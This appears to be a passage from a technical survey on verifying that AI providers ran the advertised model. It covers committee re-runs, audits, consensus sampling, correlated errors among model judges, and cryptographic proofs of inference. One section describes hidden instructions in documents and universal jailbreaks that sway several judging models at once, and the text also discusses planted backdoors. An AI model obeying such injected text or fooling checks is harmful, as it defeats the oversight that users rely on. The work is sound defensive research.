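To guard against bad committees, Wang and colleagues allow appeals to a second, larger committee. They argue that honest providers will appeal when a bad committee rejects them, while dishonest ones will not, because they expect to lose and pay for the second round. This protects providers better than users, because a provider has no reason to appeal when a dishonest committee accepts its false reply. They say that a verifier may also dispute a result, but they work out rewards and fines only for appeals by rejected providers.

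### Auditing a random sample

Certifying every reply with 21 full re-runs would multiply the cost of inference by 22. A cheaper option is to check a small random share of the replies and punish any provider caught cheating. If auditors check each reply with probability p, the chance that they catch at least one of m false replies is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If auditors check a random 1% of replies, a provider that sends 300 false ones gets caught with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. This assumes that a check always exposes a false reply. If checks expose only half of the false replies they examine, the probability falls to 78%. The auditors must also choose which replies to check after the provider has committed to them, and in a way the provider cannot predict.

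Auditing works well against a provider that cuts costs by serving a cheaper model to thousands of people. It gives much weaker protection to someone who relies on a single answer, because a provider with a strong reason to falsify that answer would face only a 1% chance of being checked.

A large enough fine can make that risk unattractive. Alves and colleagues write the provider's expected gain from one false reply as

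(1 − p)G − pS

where G is what the provider gains if nobody notices and S is the deposit it loses if someone does. Cheating loses money on average only if S is greater than G(1 − p)/p. At a 1% audit rate, the deposit must be more than 99 times the gain. Prediction markets are among the uses that Alves and colleagues propose, and a false ruling worth $1 million to the provider would call for a deposit of more than $99 million. The same deposit also cannot deter several such frauds at once, because the provider can lose it only once.

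EigenAI combines random audits with challenges. Each result is provisional for a fixed period, during which anyone can demand a vote by a committee that re-runs the request and can take the provider's deposit. This keeps costs close to those of ordinary inference, but it relies on someone checking the results. Users who cannot run the model themselves have little reason to suspect a plausible reply.

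### When one honest party is enough

A majority vote fails if most members lie. "Refereed delegation" avoids this by checking disagreements instead of counting votes. The client gives the same task to at least two parties. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step at which their computations diverge and repeats only that step. The client can act as the referee, because repeating one step takes little computing power.

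Verde applies this to neural networks. A model is a long sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each party hashes the inputs and outputs of each operation. Suppose the two lists of hashes agree up to operation 500 and differ at operation 501. If the parties agree on the inputs to operation 501 but not on its output, the referee gets the inputs and performs the operation itself. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the committed weights or to an earlier operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

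Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a two-server protocol that narrows the dispute down to one artificial neuron. They number all the neurons so that each one depends only on earlier ones. For every neuron k, each server commits to the pair

A_k = [a_k, H(a_0, …, a_(k−1))]

where a_k is the neuron's activation and the hash covers all the activations before it. If the servers agree on A_k, they agree on everything up to that point. The referee therefore starts in the middle. If the two values match there, the first disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. Each round halves the range, so a computation with a billion activations takes about 30 rounds. The referee then recalculates the one disputed activation from inputs that both servers accept and weights that match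 the public commitment.

Both protocols compare hashes, so they work only if inference is exactly repeatable. Otherwise any rounding difference would make two honest servers seem to disagree. The protocols also can't detect a false answer that all the parties return, because there is no dispute to trigger a check.

| Design | Who must be honest | Required match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (VeriLLM) | More than half of all verifiers in the pool | Within a tolerance | About 1% of inference per check, by their estimate |
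| Alves and colleagues (EigenAI) | Holders of at least two-thirds of the deposits | Exact, on the same type of GPU | 1.8% slower inference, plus full re-runs when someone disputes a result |
| Arun and colleagues (Verde) | One of the parties running the model, and the referee | Exact, on any supported GPU | At least two runs, each 58% to 98% slower on an A100 |
| Anchuri and colleagues (two servers) | One of the two servers, and the referee | Exact | Two runs, plus the commitments and any dispute |

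Verde needs the fewest honest parties but the most computing in routine use. Two runs at its slower speed take three to four times as much computing as one ordinary run. Wang and colleagues' requirement is less clear than the table suggests, because an appendix to their paper says one honest verifier per task is enough. They mean a verifier who overturns a bad vote with a cryptographic proof of the error, which would take far more computing than a normal check.

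### Members who do not check, collude or use several names

Most providers are honest most of the time, so a committee member who approves every result without rerunning the model will nearly always be right, and will earn the same reward as a member who reran it. If many members do this, the certificate has little value, even though nobody meant to deceive.

Wang and colleagues counter this by checking each verifier's work. The verifier commits to the activations it calculated before learning which ones it will have to reveal. A random draw then selects the positions to check, and the verifier loses part of its deposit if its values there are wrong. A verifier that skips the computation and gets each value wrong with probability α passes n checks with probability at most (1 − α)^n. With α at one half, 14 checks reduce this to less than one in 10,000.

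The method stops a lazy member who works alone, but not one who gets help from the provider. The provider already has a full set of activations and can send them to its allies before they commit. Sealed votes have the same limit, since they prevent copying only among members who do not cooperate.

Collusion is hard to rule out because committee members with different names may share interests. Arun and colleagues leave this problem open and note that parties renting machines in the same data centre could also fail together. The formula for dishonest majorities uses the number of accounts, so a provider that registers 1,000 accounts in a pool of 1,100 controls almost every committee.

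The usual defence against fake accounts is to require a deposit for every account, or to make each member's chance of selection proportional to its deposit. Splitting money among many accounts then brings no advantage. In Wang and colleagues' system, members who leave must also wait before withdrawing their money, so that they cannot cheat and then take it out at once. Deposits make influence expensive, but they do not make members independent, because a rich provider could still buy 30% of the pool. A committee of named universities or auditing firms would avoid fake accounts, but users would then have to trust whoever chose the members.

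### Access to the weights and the prompt

Committee members need a model's weights to re-run it. If the weights are open, members need only the hardware to run them, but a company with secret weights would have to give copies to the committee, and any member could leak them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot use their method on closed models, though a company could use it to check its own servers.

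Anchuri and colleagues' main protocol needs only one server and reduces how much of the model the checker has to see. The provider commits to the weights and to every activation. The checker picks a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input, and recalculates each neuron along it. This requires only the weights that feed into those neurons. Checking scattered neurons would not work as well, because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the later layers.

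The provider can produce this evidence in milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs took minutes in the systems the paper compares. But the guarantee is weaker, because the security argument covers a provider that honestly runs a different model, not one that fabricates activations to fool the test. In the experiments, several attempts at fabrication failed. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so many checks could gradually expose a secret model.

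The prompt raises a similar problem, because a member who re-runs a request has to read it. A committee of 21 gives 21 more parties access to what may be a medical question or a confidential contract. EigenAI publishes prompts and replies only in encrypted form, and decrypts them for a committee only inside attested hardware. This hides them from the members, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pose as a genuine machine and obtain the decryption key. Alves and colleagues also list the provider among the parties that never see the prompt, but the provider has to process the prompt to run the model, so this would hold only if it used protected hardware too. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, lets outsiders check a result without seeing the weights or the prompt.

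## Can a committee of different models certify that an answer is acceptable?

A committee of different models can certify that most of its members judged an answer acceptable. Their approval is evidence that the answer is good, which neither trusted hardware nor re-execution can provide. This evidence is weaker when the models often make the same mistakes.

The committee's approval gives no evidence about which model wrote the answer. A committee of other models would probably reject the earlier reply "Sydney", since most language models correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But it would approve "Canberra" from a reseller that charges for a large model and runs a small one, because the members receive only the text.

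### How GenLayer's validators reach a decision

GenLayer is a blockchain (a shared ledger that many separate computers maintain) for contracts that call for judgement, such as an insurance contract that pays out if a hurricane hits Florida. The computers that approve transactions, called validators, each run a language model. Some use GPT, and others may use Claude, LLaMA or another capable model. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* (2025) describes the approval procedure.

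1. A verifiable random function picks five validators, one of which becomes the leader.
2. The leader runs the contract, puts any questions in it to its own model, and shares the inputs and the result.
3. The other validators run the contract with their own models and compare their results with the leader's.
4. If a majority find the results equivalent, the network accepts the transaction. Otherwise a new leader takes over and the process starts again.

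The contract's developer writes the rule that decides when two answers are equivalent. Two answers about the hurricane might count as equivalent if both confirm that it happened and roughly agree on its category and location. A loose rule can let a wrong detail through even when every model is good. Developers can also switch the comparison off to save fees and accept the leader's output, but then the committee certifies nothing about that part of the result.

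For a short period after each decision, anyone can post a bond and appeal. Extra validators join and vote on the existing result. If they overturn it, the network doubles the set of validators, keeping the number odd. A new leader then proposes a result, and all validators, past and present, vote on it. Appeals can continue until every validator on the network has taken part.

An earlier post, GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* (2024), contrasts this design with proof of inference, which verifies that a particular model ran but leaves the decision to that one model. But neither post describes a way for outsiders to check which model a validator used, so five validators that had all chosen the same cheap model would look like a diverse panel. Random selection also leaves the risk, calculated in the previous section, that dishonest members will capture the committee.

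### Consensus sampling

GenLayer's posts give no bound on how often a majority approves a bad answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove one for a different procedure in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They address harms that nobody can reliably find by reading the output, such as a message hidden in an image or a security flaw planted in a long program, so their method compares how likely each model was to produce the output.

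The user chooses k models, a number s of them to treat as safe (without saying which), and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the procedure picks a model at random, lets it generate an answer y, and asks all k models for the probability that they would have given y. It then returns y with probability

A(y) = (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If no answer passes within R rounds, the procedure abstains.

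Suppose a committee has three models, two of them safe, and they assign "Canberra" probabilities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The two smallest probabilities average 0.625 and all three average 0.65, so the answer passes with probability 0.625/0.65, or about 96%. If the third model is malicious and assigns a probability of 0.9 to an answer containing a hidden message, while the two safe models each assign it one in a million, that answer passes about once in 300,000 attempts.

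The guarantee covers every possible set U of unsafe answers:

P(output is in U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

where a model's risk is its own probability of producing something in U. The proof is short. In any round, the chance of returning y is the average of all k probabilities times A(y), which is just the average of the s smallest. That cannot exceed the average probability that the s safest models give y. Adding up over the unsafe answers gives the bound for one round, and R rounds can multiply it by at most R. Nobody has to define U or know which models are safe.

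If the safe models' risk is one in a million, ten rounds raise it to at most one in 100,000. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) points out that the guarantee is of little use against harms that even good models produce fairly often. If current models have a 5% chance of giving in to a prompt that tries to bypass their safety training, ten rounds raise the limit to 50%, which is too high to be useful protection.

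The price is abstention. If more than half of the models are safe, and Δ is the probability that the safe ones have in common, then

P(abstain) ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R

With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this comes to 0.9^R. The procedure abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and 4% with thirty, but going from ten to thirty also triples the bound on risk. The method's main weakness is that it depends on overlap between the safe models. Two good models asked for a long essay will almost never give much probability to the same text, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. The method works much better for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

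One test of consensus sampling used images from three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The attack was deliberately simple, and with only 30 prompts the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

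The procedure also requires probabilities from every model, which many commercial services do not provide. "Safe" here means unlikely to produce a particular harm, which is different from being correct. If all three models were likely to give the wrong answer "Sydney", the procedure would return it.

### Repeated checking with regeneration

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method that needs only yes-or-no votes. One model writes an answer and n checkers vote on it. If at least k approve, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the first model writes a new one, and the checkers vote again.

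If each checker approves a given answer with probability a, the answer passes with probability

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

If a fraction b of the generated answers are bad, and checkers approve good and bad answers at rates g and h, the share of bad answers among those that pass is

b·P(h) / (b·P(h) + (1 − b)·P(g))

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers running the same model approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. If at least three of six checkers must approve an answer, 95% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones would pass, so the formula predicts that about 15% of accepted answers will be wrong. Of 1,000 accepted answers, 15.6% were wrong, and the process cost 6.6 times as much as answering without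 checks. (The paper gives the threshold as four, but its prediction and the number of rejected answers both match three. With a threshold of four, the formula would predict that about 4% of accepted answers are wrong.) In the second experiment, a customer service bot had to protect a password, and the method cut leaks from 22% to 3.2%.

Watts and Sokol prove that, with well-chosen n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises. By their more cautious estimate, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds 10 to 13 times the price of an unchecked answer, so a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 to 160 times that price. They extrapolated these figures from at most 100 sampled answers per task, which is too few to reveal a rare bad answer that checkers tend to approve.

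The proof assumes that the answer with the highest approval rate is a safe one. Suppose checkers approve one wrong answer 90% of the time and the best right answer 80% of the time. With 20 checkers and 18 approvals required, the wrong answer passes 68% of the time and the right one 21%, and adding checkers widens the gap. Watts and Sokol say that nobody can fully guarantee that this assumption holds when the number of possible answers is enormous.

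All the checkers in these experiments were versions of one model, and their votes differed only because of random sampling. More votes give a more precise estimate of the model's judgment, but they cannot correct a mistake it makes consistently. Watts and Sokol note that the checkers could come from other model families, which would help if those families make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

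The case for mixing models rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 and that GenLayer cites as the basis of its design. Suppose n judges, with n odd, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n

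If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, exactly three are right in 20.5% of cases, exactly four in 41.0%, and all five in 32.8%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, rising to 98.0% with nine such judges.

By the same theorem, if each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five judges is right only 32% of the time. A panel is therefore less accurate than a single judge on questions that mislead most of its members.

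As in committees that re-run a model, raising the threshold lets fewer false answers pass but blocks more true ones. If each of the five judges is wrong about 20% of false answers and 20% of true ones, requiring four approvals instead of three cuts the share of false answers that pass from 5.8% to 0.7%, but raises the share of true answers blocked from 5.8% to 26%.

### What correlation does to a panel

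All of these figures assume independent errors. When judges tend to err on the same questions, a panel contains less information than its size suggests. Let v be the variance of one judge's error and ρ the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of n errors then has variance

v · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

whereas the average of m independent errors has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

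m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ = 2.

The formula describes how much an average varies, and doesn't by itself give the accuracy of a vote. Suppose that 10% of questions contain a trap that misleads every judge, and that on the rest each judge errs independently one time in nine. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.44. Five such judges reach the right verdict by majority vote 89.0% of the time, compared with 94.2% for five fully independent judges of the same accuracy. Even a thousand of them could not exceed 90%, because the traps would mislead them all.

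*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems of several AI agents, proves the general version. As a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each judge is more likely than not to fail, plus half the share in which each judge has exactly a 50% chance of failing. Even a weak correlation between the judges' failures can matter when the target error rate is very low. In the paper's example, where each judge fails 5.5% of the time and failures have a correlation of 0.12, the majority's error rate has a floor of 0.7% if the shared failures come from traps like those above. The floor could be as high as 3.1% under other patterns.

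### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of the excess agreement may come from wrong options that would mislead people as well as models, but shared errors harm a committee's vote just as much whatever their cause.

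More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues took account of company and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure built to separate similarity from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore compares the observed agreement c with the agreement e expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

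κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and, when available, uses the probabilities each model gives to the options.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others, without giving them an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A committee may therefore be too lenient with a provider whose model resembles the committee's members.

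Two studies measured how much such errors reduce a vote's accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes reached about 94%.

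All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that the error rate would be 0.02% if the judges were independent. Certifying an answer only when all nine models agreed would thus have covered under a third of the items, and about one certificate in eleven would have been false.

Ambiguity does not fully explain this result, although many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and a model that disagrees with most annotators may have a defensible reading. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes. On a separate test in which judges picked the better of two replies, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and counted as 1.99 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before voting raised the correlation. Except for one method that gave erratic results, more sophisticated ways of combining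 the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer because models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

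The results of Manrique and colleagues suggest that majority voting helps somewhat, although they conclude that it does not. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. The vote beat that average by ten percentage points and outscored 11 of the models, so it would have helped someone who did not know which model was best. A majority vote of independent judges with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so the models' vote missed most of the gain that independence would have brought.

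Models' errors are also correlated when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the average of the three forecasts was worth about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

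Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a figure from earlier research. The comparison is rough because the measure subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently.

### Questions on which every model fails

Averages over pairs can miss the worst case for a committee, in which every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied this case with 67 models from 21 providers. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, any method that returns one of the members' answers, such as a vote, can be right on at most a share 1 − β of the questions.

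All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, which gives a β of 0.052 and a ceiling of 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a β of only 0.023. The exact ratio between the observed and predicted β is uncertain because the observed value rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found the same kind of gap on harder mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

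Pairwise correlations cannot determine β, because committees with the same pairwise statistics can fail together at different rates. For example, three judges could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two. If either none or exactly two of them err on each question, they never all fail together. If either exactly one or all three err on each question, they all fail together on a quarter of the questions.

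Question format also affects how often every model in a committee fails. Chen tested models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but without them there were 10 questions that no model got right. Most of the studies above used multiple-choice questions, so they may understate how often a whole committee fails on open-ended ones.

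The ceiling applies to methods that must return an answer. A certifying committee can refuse to approve one, so it can avoid approving a false answer even when no member can answer the question correctly. It is safe only if the members make different mistakes or detect their own uncertainty. On such a question, the committee would probably also reject a correct answer from the provider.

### The figures are not interchangeable

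These studies all report that models err together, but they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer | 60% on one leaderboard | Does not show how often both are wrong |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce | Rises with capability | Assumes that wrong options are equally attractive |
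| Kohli | Correlation between two judges' records of right and wrong answers | 0.39 | Counts two different wrong answers as the same error |
| Manrique and colleagues | How often models that fail a question choose the same wrong option | 87% | Only three wrong options to choose from |
| Spiro | Correlation between the errors in two models' probability forecasts | 0.77 | Partly reflects shared uncertainty |
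| Chen | How often all 67 models are wrong | 5.2% | Rests on 17 questions |

The formula for effective votes needs a correlation, so the 60%, for instance, should not be used in it. Kohli's figure suits the formula when it is applied to votes, and Spiro's when it is applied to averages of forecasts. The correlation also depends on how it is calculated. On the mathematics problems, Chen obtained 0.53 from the models' records of right and wrong answers. The same records gave 0.78 under a method that estimates the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to succeed or fail.

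### Can a committee choose models that fail differently?

Supporters of committees can reply that the models can be chosen to be less correlated than a random set. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes instead of 2.2.

Choosing models from different developers reduces their shared errors less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, two models from the same company agreed in their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. Both effects are small compared with the agreement that remains between unrelated models. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.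 Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Shared training data is a plausible reason. Spiro suggests it, along with similar architectures and training on human feedback, but tested none of the three. Developers of closed models rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to use it in choosing models for a committee.

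Lower correlation also does not guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two judges both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. If both rates are 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and halving the error rates reduces them to 2.0%. A committee that replaces a good judge with a weaker but more unusual one can therefore end up worse off.

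Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in practice from combining models of different families. They paired 15 open models from five families and applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activations to label claims as true or false. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models got wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

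Measuring diversity directly works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of reply x, and xy is two replies joined together, the distance between them is

D(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

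Two replies with similar structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. To keep length and letter frequency from counting as diversity, Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each reply and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the shuffled versions.

The remaining distance helped predict which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from other panels of equal ability. Choosing the panels required no answer key. But when Tieman and Markou required four votes out of five, as a cautious certifier might, the diverse panels mostly abstained more often and were no more accurate on the questions they did answer.

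They suspect that the gains are modest because existing models differ so little. Their 38 models came from 20 providers, but the replies had similar meanings and differed only modestly in structure.

The quality of the members matters too. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was ten percentage points worse on hard questions and two points worse on easier ones, because weaker members outvoted the strongest. When the models were about equally good, three different models beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points on average, though the advantage was smaller and not statistically clear on a second benchmark. Anyone assembling a committee should therefore first find models of similar strength, then choose ones that differ from each other.

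### One input that sways several models

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but an attacker can also mislead the judges deliberately, for example with a document that contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim. GenLayer argues that fooling three models out of five is harder than fooling one. If an attack worked on each model 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would fool a majority only 0.9% of the time. But if any text that fools one model also fools the other four, the committee is no safer than a single model.

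Kalai and colleagues note that current language models are often vulnerable to "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that get past the safety training of many models from different developers. They therefore expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send text, whereas a backdoor attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models, which probably means compromising several developers.

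Choosing validators at random gives little protection against an attack that works on most models. An attacker can test a text on popular models in advance and submit it once it works on nearly all of them. If a contract requires its validators to read a web page, whoever controls the page can attack all five at once, and an appeal adds more validators that read the same page.

GenLayer advises developers to keep users' text out of prompts where possible. It also recommends "greyboxing", in which each validator paraphrases and filters the input before its model sees it. Each validator should configure this step differently from the others, so that an attacker cannot predict the exact words any model will receive. Greyboxing could break attacks that depend on a precise string of characters, but it would do less against a well-written false document, because a faithful paraphrase preserves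 the false claim.

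## What do cryptographic proofs guarantee beyond this, and what do they cost?

Neither a stolen hardware key nor a dishonest committee majority is enough to get a false cryptographic proof of inference accepted. But in two 2026 systems, Sable and FlashProve, proving a result takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November as a joint project with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems. Sable comes from the company MoonMath.ai. The two differ in many details but follow the same outline.

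1. The provider rewrites the model as an exact function on whole numbers, so that the same input always gives the same result.
2. It publishes a commitment to the weights of this integer model.
3. It runs the model on a request and records the intermediate results of every layer.
4. It commits to that record. Random numbers then select equations that the record must satisfy at each layer, and the provider's answers to them form the proof.
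5. Anyone who has the commitment, the request, the reply and the proof can run a checking program, which needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

### Catching a wrong matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix of activations, X, by a matrix of weights, W. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check such a product without repeating it. Suppose the provider claims that XW = Y, with

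X = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = [19 22; 43 51]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry of Y should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by it:

X(Wr) = X(28, 38) = (104, 236)

Yr = (104, 239)

The results differ, so Y is wrong. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and this check takes about 50 million.

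A wrong product passes the check only if r cancels its errors. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies a given error makes the errors cancel. If the verifier draws each entry from p possible values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p.

The provider must not know r before it commits to Y. If it knew r would be (2, 3), it could change the second row of Y to (46, 48). Both entries are wrong, but 2 × 46 + 3 × 48 = 236, so the row would pass. Proof systems usually prevent this by computing the random numbers as a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The provider can still keep altering a commitment to get new random numbers until a wrong answer passes, so designers have to make the chance of success on each attempt extremely small.

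### Checking the product without the weights

Freivalds' method requires the verifier to hold W. Sable uses a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole product to a claim about a single number calculated from the weights.

Take the first entry of Y, which is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The numbers 1 and 2 are activations, and 5 and 7 are weights. Draw a straight line through each pair:

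a(t) = 1 + t, b(t) = 5 + 2t

At t = 0 the lines give the first activation and weight, and at t = 1 they give the second. Their product is

g(t) = a(t) · b(t) = 5 + 7t + 2t²

and g(0) + g(1) = 19, as claimed. The provider sends g, and the verifier confirms the sum. The verifier then picks a random t, say 3, for which g(3) = 44, and asks for a(3) and b(3). The provider answers 4 and 11, which multiply to 44.

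To claim 20 instead of 19, the provider would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Because t has billions of possible values, the false quadratic would almost certainly fail. Real layers involve sums of thousands of products. The provider and verifier repeat the step, and each round halves the number of products, so 4,096 products take 12 rounds.

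Two claims remain. The first activations come from the prompt, which the verifier knows. Activations in each later layer are the previous layer's output, so the claim that a(3) = 4 must then be proved about the previous layer. Solberg describes these claims as flowing backward from the output to the prompt.

The claim that b(3) = 11 has to match the commitment. Sable uses a Reed–Solomon code to encode the weights as a string twice as long, then publishes the Merkle root of that string. Any two different sets of weights give strings that differ in more than half of their positions. A provider that answered from other weights would therefore probably fail at any randomly chosen position, and the verifier examines many.

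### Turning a model into whole numbers

A proof cannot tolerate the rounding differences that committees have to allow for, because its equations either hold or fail. Sable therefore defines an integer version of the model that specifies every rounding step exactly. Matrix products take 8-bit inputs, and the results passed between layers have 24 bits.

Some steps, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. The integer model replaces each such step with a public table of input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

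The equations also use a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a prime p. This keeps the numbers small enough for a processor to handle quickly, but it lets some false statements look true. If p were 7, for example, 12 would count as 5, so 3 × 4 = 5 would look true. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers reaches at most about 537 million, so it can't wrap around. Solberg attaches a bound like this to every operation in the model, because a single missing bound could let a provider change the computation and still pass.

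When Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, processes one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the record of all these steps contains about 600 billion numbers and 700 billion table lookups. This does not fit in memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes what it cannot store.

### Soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is sound if nobody can make the checking program accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. For Sable, Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, for each round in which a cheating provider could succeed by chance. The calculation makes the standard assumption that the hash function is perfectly random. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve also relies on hash functions, and that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers.

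The soundness of a cryptographic proof does not depend on who owns the machine. A provider that opens its own server and reads every key in it still cannot prove that an answer came from the advertised model when it did not. Cryptographic proofs also do not require a particular kind of chip. Song objects to attestation partly because it requires particular confidential GPUs and does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

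A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. More precisely, someone who does not know the secret could produce a simulated proof that no verifier could distinguish from a real one. The exchange above lacks this property because it reveals that b(3) = 11. If a second proof reveals that b(5) = 15, anyone can find the line through the two points and recover both weights.

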